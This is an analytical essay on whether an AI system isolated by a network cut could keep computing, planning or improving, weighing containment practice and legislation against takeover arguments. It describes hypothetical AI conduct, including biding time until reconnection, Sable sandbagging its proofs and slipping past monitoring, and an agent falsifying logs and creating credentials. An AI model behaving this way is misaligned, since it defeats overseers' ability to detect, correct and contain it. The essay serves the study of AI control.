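# Can an AI system cut off from the network use the time to plan and improve?

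## What a network cut stops and what it leaves running

When a computer system starts doing damage, the people responsible for it can switch it off or make a network cut, which severs its connections to the outside but leaves its power and chips on. Security teams have long used network cuts against viruses and intruders. In 2026, American legislators and AI companies were also discussing ways to stop an AI system after a loss of control, when human oversight no longer constrains the system enough to prevent serious harm. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes an AI "kill switch" as either an emergency shutdown or a control that revokes the system's internet access.

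Unlike a shutdown, a network cut leaves an AI system able to keep computing. It might use the offline time, before somebody restores its connections, to refine plans, learn about its surroundings or become more capable. In that case the cut would delay the harm and might make it worse. How far this is possible depends first on what a running AI system consists of and which of its parts need the outside world.

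### How a model runs, and what calls it

A system such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a model, which is stored as a set of files. The files contain the model's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, which are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to an input. To use the model, software copies the weights from disk into the memory of specialized chips, which need electricity and cooling. Software converts the input text into numbers, and the chips pass these through the weights layer by layer to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, does not change the weights.

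A model computes only when a program calls it, which means giving it some text and requesting a continuation. A chatbot's program calls the model when a person sends a message, while an agent's program calls it repeatedly in a loop. Suppose the agent's task is to find a fault in some software. The program sends the model the task, and the model outputs a request to open a certain file. The program opens the file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. Next, the model outputs a request to run a test, the program runs it, and the loop continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds without anyone typing. Each call starts from only the weights and the supplied text, so any continuity the agent has comes from that growing text and the notes it saves to disk.

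An isolated system keeps working only if something on its side of the cut keeps calling the model, such as an unfinished loop, a nightly scheduled job, or another agent assigning it work. If the loop reaches a step limit or crashes on an unhandled error, the model sits idle even though the hardware is still on.

The effect of a network cut depends on where these parts run. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the most powerful models run in corporate data centers and not on the user's own device. The looping program may run elsewhere, on an office laptop or a rented server. If the data center is cut off from that laptop, the agent stops at once because the program can no longer call the model. If the loop and the model are in the same building, the next call still goes through. A request to fetch a web page fails, but the error message comes back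 as text, and the model's next output takes the failure into account.

For a model split across several computers to keep running offline, the cut must also leave the links between those computers intact. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), notes that very powerful systems run across multiple computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Those computers constantly exchange data over fast internal links. If responders isolated every machine from the others, a model whose weights were spread over several of them could not run, even with the power on.

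### What goes and what stays

An agent cut off from the network loses web search, hosted software and any other service that another company runs. It also can't use its online accounts. Passwords and access keys may still be on the disk, but the agent can't reach the servers that accept them. They will work again at reconnection unless someone has revoked them. The agent can't make payments either, because a payment requires sending a message to a bank. It also stops receiving new information, so its knowledge of the outside world is no more recent than the cut.

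A network cut separates the isolated copy from copies of the model elsewhere but does not stop them. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines, because pulling the plug is unlikely to work against agents that can. They add that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. In an interview that Giella cites, however, Bill Gates said AI systems are not yet at the point of seizing computers on their own and resisting shutdown. If Gates is wrong, isolating one site solves only a small part of the problem, and the danger in the meantime comes from the copies that nobody isolated.

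A network cut leaves inference running and doesn't remove anything stored on the local disks or on other machines inside the same boundary. A leading developer's research site might hold training data, experimental code and several other models, while a rented rack might hold only one model and the program that serves it. Colgan and colleagues point out that serving a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

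Training can also continue if the system has training software, data to train on, and chips with several times the memory that inference requires. It also needs permission to start the job, write a new set of weights, and make the serving program load them in place of the old ones. Whether a system can learn anything worthwhile from material it has produced itself is a harder question. A cut may even free some chips that had been serving customers, since they fall idle when requests stop. An agent inside could use them if it had permission to instruct the software that assigns chips to jobs.

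### Full and partial cuts, and how long they last

A full network cut closes every channel, while a partial cut leaves one open, such as a human operator who reads the screen, an internal network, or a store of approved software. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe narrow and broad versions of each kind of intervention. A narrow network cut blocks a single internet address, and a broad one severs connections among many. Blocking an address may be enough against a person misusing a commercial model, but they expect that a combination of broader measures may be necessary against an agent that has left its enclosure without the operator's knowledge.

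A full cut is hard to achieve from outside. Blocking every path into a facility means reaching many private companies, as Colgan and colleagues observe, and one missed path leaves the facility connected. Even with every cable disconnected, people still walk in and out of the building, and a technician who reads a model's output and acts on it gives the model a fairly wide channel to the outside.

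Cuts also differ in duration. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) suggests that responders consider how long a containment measure will last. Its examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that must be removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution. A permanent network cut with the power left on would make little sense, because someone would be paying to run and cool chips that no one can use. Sooner or later the owner will switch the machines off, wipe them or reconnect them. The cuts that matter here are therefore mostly temporary and end in reconnection, which can happen by decision, under pressure from customers who need the service, or by mistake.

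### Why responders cut the network before the power

Ordinary incident response already favors disconnecting machines over powering them down. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls for isolating affected machines immediately. If several appear infected, the organization should take the network offline at the switch. If it can't, staff should unplug network cables and take devices off the Wi-Fi. They should power down only the machines they can't disconnect, because cutting the power erases volatile memory and any evidence in it.

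The rule is old. *Targeted Cyber Intrusion Detection and Mitigation Strategies (Update B)*, archived guidance from ICS-CERT, the US government's former response team for industrial control systems, gives the same advice and goes further. It says responders should record open connections and running processes before they disconnect a machine, and copy its memory before they cut the power. If they have to cut the power, they should pull the plug from the wall, because an orderly shutdown can destroy data. NIST's 2025 guide, which replaced a 2012 version, is less directive. It gives moving a compromised machine to an isolated network and halting an infected container (a walled-off software environment) as examples of containment, without ranking them.

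These habits developed in response to attackers working remotely. Disconnecting the machine cuts off a human attacker, and at worst the machine continues to follow instructions it already has. But an AI agent whose loop and model are both inside the boundary can keep computing while the machine is isolated to preserve evidence. It may also be able to alter that evidence if it has permission to write to the logs. NIST warns of a similar risk when responders divert an attacker into a sandbox, a controlled environment, to watch what happens. The deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems.

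The forensic argument for leaving an AI system running is also weaker than the same argument for a laptop with a virus, because less evidence is at stake. Weights, saved notes and logs are stored on disk and survive a loss of power. The text and intermediate results in working memory do not, but responders can copy much of that before halting the program. Responders who control the machines can usually get the evidence they need without leaving the system running offline for long.

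CISA advises staff to coordinate by telephone and isolate all affected systems at once, because intruders may monitor an organization's messages to find out whether anyone has noticed them. This advice applies even more strongly to an AI agent with access to company email, which could learn of a planned network cut and save locally whatever it would need afterward.

Evidence is only one reason for the order. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps, and put cutting electrical power last because it is the least precise and most costly. They don't record whether the model keeps computing after each step, so the table adds a column for that.

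| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail | Does the model still compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Yes |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that no human knows about | Yes |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control | Only in such copies |
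| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | No |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, landlords of shared data centers | Many parties must act, and legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Yes |
| 6 | Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computing capacity abroad | Until backup power runs out |

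Network cuts appear on rungs 2 and 5, but in different circumstances. On rung 2, the party that disconnects the system generally controls the machines too, or has a contract with whoever does. It can shut the machines down an hour later, so any time the system spends running offline is that party's choice. Rung 5 applies after the developer and the data center operator have both failed to act. By then, nobody cooperative may control the hardware, and the system could keep computing for as long as it has electricity. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, and they conclude that US officials could not at present cut the power both quickly and lawfully.

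In the white paper's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased space, where the original developer has no control over it. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates new credentials for itself and feeds the firm falsified logs. If carriers then cut the site off, the firm's logs would show nothing wrong, so it would have good reason to demand its connection back.

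Companies are trying to make shutdown faster. OpenAI overhauled its response system after agents built on its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." If such a shutdown worked, it would leave the AI system no time to plan or improve offline.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

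Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, which may include any of these four measures.

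An order to stop inference ends the computing, but if an order only terminates user access, a loop inside the company could go on calling the model after customers can no longer reach it. The bill does not mention disconnecting a system from the network, and terminating access is the closest thing in it to a partial cut.

A company under an order must also preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of its operation. Investigators can use the preserved weights to study what went wrong, and someone can use them to start the model again later. The system can't think in between because no computation happens while the weights are only stored on a disk.

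The bill has few provisions for returning a system to normal service. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary has not ruled within five days, the request fails. The company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no maximum length for an order and does not require a system to pass any test before it returns to service.

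The bill's coverage also has gaps. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

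According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, though Lieu, newly elected to the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, wants it passed before the current Congress ends. Giella reports that in September the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican.

### Four conditions for mere postponement

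A network cut merely postpones harm if four conditions hold together. Should any one of them fail, the cut has achieved more than delay.

1. The system keeps working toward something harmful. Something on its side of the cut has to go on calling the model, and the calls have to serve a harmful end. An agent that spends a week retrying a failed download meets the first half of this and not the second.
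2. The time makes it more able. More computing has to yield better plans, useful knowledge or greater skill, using only what was inside the boundary when the cut came.
3. Its plans still fit the world afterward. Passwords change and people patch software while the system is away, so a longer cut, which helps with the second condition, hurts here.
4. Somebody reconnects it before defenders have caught up. With a partial cut the system may not need to wait, if the channel left open is wide enough to act through.

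## The view that cutting the network only postpones the harm

Some writers on AI risk expect all four conditions to hold for a sufficiently capable system. Much of their case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and especially from its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mostly discuss systems that nobody suspects yet or that developers confined from the start, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a system that is cut off later.

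### Waiting for reconnection

The book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI more intelligent than people would have good reason to "bide its time" and hide its plans until nobody could respond. People who discover that an AI is working against them can retrain it or switch it off, so a failed early attempt could end its chances of succeeding. It loses little by waiting if its position is improving anyway. This argument holds only if the system keeps an aim from one day to the next, which is doubtful for some present systems.

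A network cut further reduces what a system loses by waiting, because it can do little else. Suppose an isolated system has a 10% chance of achieving its goal by acting now, perhaps through the technician who reads its screen, and a 60% chance if somebody reconnects it unaltered. Waiting gives it better odds if the chance of being reconnected unaltered is above one in six. That chance depends largely on the responders. If they always wipe the machines and load an older version before restoring access, the system has no incentive to wait, but it has more reason to act at once through any channel still open.

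MIRI expects people to be lax. According to the website, AI companies have repeatedly observed their models planning to steal their own weights, and each time dismissed it on the grounds that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. A company that explains away such incidents might well reconnect a system early. But the website describes an AI that escapes before anyone knows there is a problem, whereas a network cut usually means somebody has noticed one. The system would have to convince operators who were already looking for the fault that they had fixed it.

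### Half a megabyte and ten years to think

Waiting helps the system more if it comes out better prepared. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is a well-known argument that much of this preparation can come from thought alone. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as binary digits and collect about 4.2 million of them, roughly half a megabyte, in the month and a half before the changes stop.

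Scientists spend the next ten years studying the message, and work out from its repetitions that it is a grid of 256 rows. To avoid fooling themselves, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the rest. They are left with two explanations: the grid may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may be a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops cell by cell according to simple rules.

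Then a second grid arrives. Within 128 digits, it fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. Physicists write equations for the motion. The third grid arrives ten years later and carries information about acceleration, which forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

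Thousands of years later, people realize that the objects in the picture are trying to teach them the word "rock," and that the senders are not very bright. After about a million years, the senders explain how to signal back. The people of Earth pretend to be stupid, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and gain power over the senders' physical world. The senders stand for us, and the people of Earth for a confined AI. The whole conversation lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for Earth, so Earth's people are about sixty billion times faster.

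Yudkowsky argues that human scientists extract only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that each additional binary digit of data can be expected to rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even within that limit, 128 digits could in principle single out one theory among more than 10^38 equally likely ones.

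In a 2023 reply, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, agrees that the first few images would teach such an AI a great deal. Two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly might be enough to infer solid, three-dimensional objects, and a third would allow theories of acceleration. After that, the amount learned from each new image falls quickly, because the 21st mostly repeats the first twenty.

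A steady fall also fits many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Newton's theory, in which masses attract each other, requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so an AI that preferred simple explanations would rank the theory low. More video of apples would not settle which theory is right. Two apples half a meter apart do attract each other, but by titotal's figures a gentle breeze pushes on them about ten billion times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out drafts to measure such a force.

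At the start of the post, titotal shows pictures of an apple and some grass and asks readers how an AI could derive general relativity from them. Later titotal reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so nobody could have found the laws of gravity in them, however long they thought.

On one point, titotal attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, that the AI would consider these theories likely. Yudkowsky says only that it would have general relativity under consideration. But titotal makes the good point that inventing a theory is not much use unless the observations give some reason to act on it. Yudkowsky's own story supports this. In it, a planet of geniuses could not decide between two theories in ten years, and could do so only once they had 128 new digits.

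The ten years were still useful, because people had already worked out the correct theory and so recognized it almost as soon as the new data came in. An isolated system could likewise use its time offline to prepare a plan for each of several situations it might find at reconnection, then choose among them just after reconnecting.

MIRI gives a similar answer to the need for data. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would have to wait for results. But it argues that more thought can often replace an experiment. Old observations may already contain the answer, or a designer can take the ten best guesses and build something that works under all of them. Its main example is general relativity,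 which explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested the theory during the eclipse of 1919.

For titotal, the same anomaly shows how much observation the theory needed, since astronomers had watched Mercury through telescopes for centuries to measure it. Both views are right. Einstein could work at a desk because other people had already made the measurements. An isolated language model can similarly draw on published science, much of which was in its training data, and titotal accepts that no real system would have as little data as the one with the webcam. But the isolated model can't learn from its training data what the responders did this morning, or deduce a new password from the laws of physics.

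### How much thinking fits into a week

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "speed superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* summarizes it as a system with the abilities of an ordinary person that thinks far more quickly. Bostrom's example, reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a human brain emulated on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. For the emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, a week without a network connection would be like 190 years.

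*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, also gives the figure of 10,000, deriving it from hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If a computer needed a thousand switching operations in sequence to do the work of one firing, it would still be 10,000 times faster. The page offers this as an illustration of what physics allows. It can't be used to estimate how fast a present language model thinks, because such a model needs many sequential steps for each fragment of a word.

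Smaller numbers still give a large total. Suppose an isolated site runs 1,000 copies of a model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In a week they do 50,000 person-weeks of thinking, which is about 960 person-years without sleep, or 4,200 working years of 2,000 hours each.

But no single copy has thought for longer than 50 weeks. The rest of the total comes from running many copies side by side, which helps less than running one copy faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to divide the work and spend time communicating. The post suggests that groups may have one advantage because their members know different things and approach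 problems differently. But copies of one model start out with the same knowledge and habits.

They also tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. With *N* copies and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

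*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

This comes to about 1.4 for ten copies and still about 1.4 for a thousand, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*. The measurements matched the formula. Accuracy stayed flat from five copies to forty and was no better than with one copy working alone.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites psychological research that found a similar pattern in people. Averaging one person's repeated guesses helped less than averaging the guesses of different people, but the gain grew when the person reconsidered the question from a different premise. When Begin and colleagues gave their ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, the group became worth about two forecasters. Mixing two model families did slightly better. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems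 via Diversity* that two agents with different configurations could match or beat sixteen identical ones. An isolated system would therefore gain more from combining answers at a research site with several unrelated models than on a rented rack with one.

Giving the copies different instructions has limited benefit, however. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a ceiling on what any number of agents can learn from the same evidence. Adding agents averages out their individual mistakes, but it cannot remove an error in the evidence or one that all of them make in reading it. For example, a thousand copies studying the same out-of-date staff directory will all find the same wrong phone number.

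These results apply to pooled judgments, where every copy answers the same question. Copies can also divide a job, such as reading a million local files, and then most of the 960 years may count as useful work. They can also divide the search for a solution that a program can check, because one success is enough and the failures do no harm. Research falls between these two cases. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that additional AI researchers may duplicate one another's work or find it hard to divide the most valuable parts.

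Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes." *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for it in its estimates of future technological progress by raising the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, an assumption taken from earlier work on human research. Doubling the researchers then increases their output by 68%, and 1,000 researchers do the work of about 178 who never duplicate each other's work. If the same discount applied to the number of copies of a model, but not to their speed, the week's total would fall from 960 years to 170.

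| How the copies work | What 1,000 copies are worth | Thinking done in a week |
|---|---|---|
| On separate tasks, with no overlap | 1,000 people | 960 years |
| On research, with the discount for duplication | 178 people | 170 years |
| On one question, pooling their answers | 1.4 people | 1.4 years |
| On one problem that has to be solved in sequence | 1 person | 50 weeks |

Automated research has shown some of this duplication in practice. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three groups of AI agents working in parallel produced 120 papers and reached an accuracy of 79.8%, while one group working alone produced 40 and reached 78.2%. The parallel groups reached their milestones sooner, but they produced three times as many papers for a gain of 1.6 percentage points.

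*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further, arguing that new insights come only in sequence, so faster thinking helps but extra agents do not. This prediction comes from a model and seems too strong, because copies can try different ideas at the same time and all adopt the one that works. Even if extra agents did not help, an isolated system running at 50 times human speed would get almost a year of thinking done in a week, while the responders would have only a week to think.

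### The Sable scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares put several of these ideas into a story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic runs its newly trained model, Sable, overnight on difficult mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable has no direct internet access. It assigns about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to acquire knowledge and improve how it thinks. Within about an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring no longer reliably detects signs of danger, and Sable begins to plan how to escape the company's restrictions.

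By morning Sable has proved a few modest theorems. It could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but held back to avoid attracting too much attention. The engineers are pleased and train the model further on the night's work. This training carries Sable's plans into later versions. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and copies start running on their networks.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the book's figures for that night. Sable thinks in lists of numbers called vectors instead of words. It produces a hundred of them a second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, more than a trillion in all. The book says that a person thinking 200 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, would need fourteen thousand years to get through a trillion words. (The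 exact product is 1.15 trillion, which would take about 16,400 years.)

Almost all of that total comes from the number of chips. A hundred vectors a second is only 30 times the human rate used in the comparison, so one chip's work overnight equals a month of a person's waking days. If Sable were 200,000 separate copies, duplication and shared mistakes would waste much of the total. The book avoids this problem by assuming a method that combines the chips into something "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn." For the video, AI in Context dropped that assumption to bring Sable closer to current models, and had it run as many separate copies.

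Sable meets all four conditions for postponement within days, but it has advantages that a system isolated after an incident would lack. Nobody at Galvanic suspects anything, and the company was going to release the model anyway. Sable's sixteen hours of thinking give it a plan and the means to hide it, but don't make it a superintelligence. After its escape, it finds that it can't yet redesign itself without changing its own goals, and it needs about three years to solve that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the details as illustrations and offer only the ending, in which humanity loses, as a prediction. The scenario shows how the conditions could all be met, but the case for expecting this has to rest on the other arguments.

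### Shutting down the whole internet

Once Sable is running on its customers' networks, isolating Galvanic would accomplish little. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a much larger cut, shutting down the global internet. He asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

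The government could try to disable the system that routes traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network providers at once, and most are probably outside the United States. It could also try to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible, because nine of the twelve organizations that run those servers are headquartered in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the address records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

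Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over a thousand exchange points where networks meet, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the ten or twenty busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would take other routes.

Vermeer concludes that an internet shutdown could make it harder for a rogue AI to spread and coordinate its copies, but that it is unlikely to be fully effective and would severely damage society. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it by some other means and organize that work without the internet, while copies on machines that still had power could go on computing.

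This strongly supports the postponement view where an AI has already spread widely, since the cut would hamper both the AI and the people hunting for it. It applies much less to a system confined to one building, where responders can reach the machines and the internet outside still works. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing a network into isolated segments or cutting the power to a data center.

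## The view that an isolated system soon stalls

There are also reasons to expect an isolated system to run out of useful work early in a cut, even if it keeps computing. If so, the second condition for postponement fails, because the extra time would not make the system more capable. People learn how the world works mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. A system without outside contact can draw conclusions only from the information it already has. It will reach the easy conclusions first, but before long its next step will depend on information it can get only from the outside world, and a faster system will just reach that point sooner.

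The best-known versions of this argument are about AI's effect on science and the economy, but they also apply, with little change, to an AI system cut off from the network.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, introduced the word "thinkism" in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He uses it for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His example comes from an essay by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) about technical difficulties that even humans could probably solve "given hundreds of years to think about it."

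Kelly replies that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how cells age just by reading all the published science and thinking about it. Biologists need experiments, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulation of a cell would run faster, but researchers would still have to check it against real cells at the cells' own pace. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, but he expects real-world processes to limit the pace much of the time, so that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

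He contrasts this with a scenario popular among believers in a sudden takeoff. An AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and a few hours later works out how artificial proteins fold. It then emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. With the network fully cut, the AI could still do only the protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did much of that step in 2020 by predicting the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences. This required experimental data, as Kelly said, but the data already existed, as it did for Einstein and Mercury's orbit. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on more than 100,000 stored results.

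Kelly also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a particle collider. This goes too far, since they could still prove new theorems. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version of the argument, he adds that persistence often matters more than intelligence, because some scientists succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. A computer can be very persistent, but it can't repeat an experiment without a laboratory.

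In 2017 Kelly argued that five assumptions behind the fear of superintelligence had no evidence to support them, though he allowed that they might come true. One was that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. AI has since solved some very hard problems, but its most striking successes have been in mathematics, which doesn't require laboratory work.

### Learning by doing

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products, and they argue that each stage has its own limits on speed.

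Feedback from use is one of these limits. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now needs to "learn by doing." His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. A company puts a few cars on the road, and they encounter situations its engineers did not foresee. The engineers fix those problems, which makes it safe to put out more cars, and the larger fleet encounters rarer situations. If a kind of accident happens once in ten million miles, a fleet has to drive about ten million miles to have one, no matter how fast its computers are.

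This loop stops altogether for an isolated system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI itself, so a system can't overcome them "simply by having AI go off and improve its own technical design." A dangerous system might try much the same thing during a network cut.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they make a related point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about jobs that speed up only in part. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

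1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If AI does half of a research project a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

A network cut is harsher, because the part of the work that needs the outside world stops completely. Suppose a project would take a person nine weeks of thinking and then one week of dealing with the outside world. An isolated system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person finishes the thinking in about 30 hours and then has to wait, whether the cut lasts two days or two months. After reconnecting, it still needs the week of outside contact. If it had stayed connected, the whole project would have taken a week and 30 hours, so a two-month cut delays it by nearly two months.

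The order of the work also matters. This system could do all its thinking in advance because the outside contact came last. If a project alternates between thinking and testing, an isolated system has to stop at the first test unless it plans for every possible result, and the number of plans grows quickly. Ten tests in a row have 1,024 possible sequences of results if each test has two possible results, and ten billion if each has ten.

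Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay and guide before the mathematical results of 2026, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. They said in the guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they predict slow effects on society, not slow progress in AI's abilities. Their position is consistent, but it also means that the mathematical results are little evidence for or against it.

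They have since added qualifications. In a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. This exception is important here because an isolated system might try to improve itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but that they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

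In the Bloomberg column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) gives another reason not to extend the trend indefinitely: the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more.

### Questions that thought cannot settle

Sometimes the system lacks a fact that it cannot work out by reasoning. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964, but their theory did not specify its mass. They learned the mass in 2012 from collisions in a particle collider 27 kilometers around. Their earlier knowledge was consistent with many values, so more thought could not have identified the right one.

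Other questions concern chaotic systems, in which small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. The weather is the standard example. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, and the error doubles every two days. After 12 days it has reached 6.4 degrees, and the forecast is nearly useless. In general, if the error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size *E* after

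*d* × log₂(*E* / *e*) days

Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend this forecast by only about 20 days. An isolated system can improve its model of the atmosphere, but it can't take new measurements, so its starting error stays the same as when it was disconnected.

People's private intentions raise a different difficulty. Suppose a manager will decide on Friday whether to reconnect the machines and has told nobody which way she is leaning. If stored emails show that she approved seven of the last ten similar requests, the system might put the chance at 70%. Reading the emails more carefully might improve the estimate, but it can't reveal a decision she hasn't made yet. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use "irreducible error" to mean the part of a forecast's error that no amount of skill can remove. They think expert election forecasters are already close to that limit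 and would benefit more from better polling than from extra computing. Prospect reports that the two also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as political revolutions.

A system doesn't always need the answer, though, if one of its plans works whatever the manager decides.

### What different tasks need

How soon an isolated system stalls therefore depends on what it is trying to do. Self-contained tasks need only logic and computing, copy-based tasks need a stored copy of the thing under study, and live tasks need contact with people, markets or physical objects.

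| Kind of task | Examples | What shows whether an attempt worked | Case for an early stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Proofs, code with tests | A proof checker or test suite on the same machines | Weak |
| Copy-based | Finding faults in stored software, studying stored documents | Running or reading the copy | Contested |
| Live | Persuasion, laboratory work, trading | A person's reaction, a physical result or a price | Strong |

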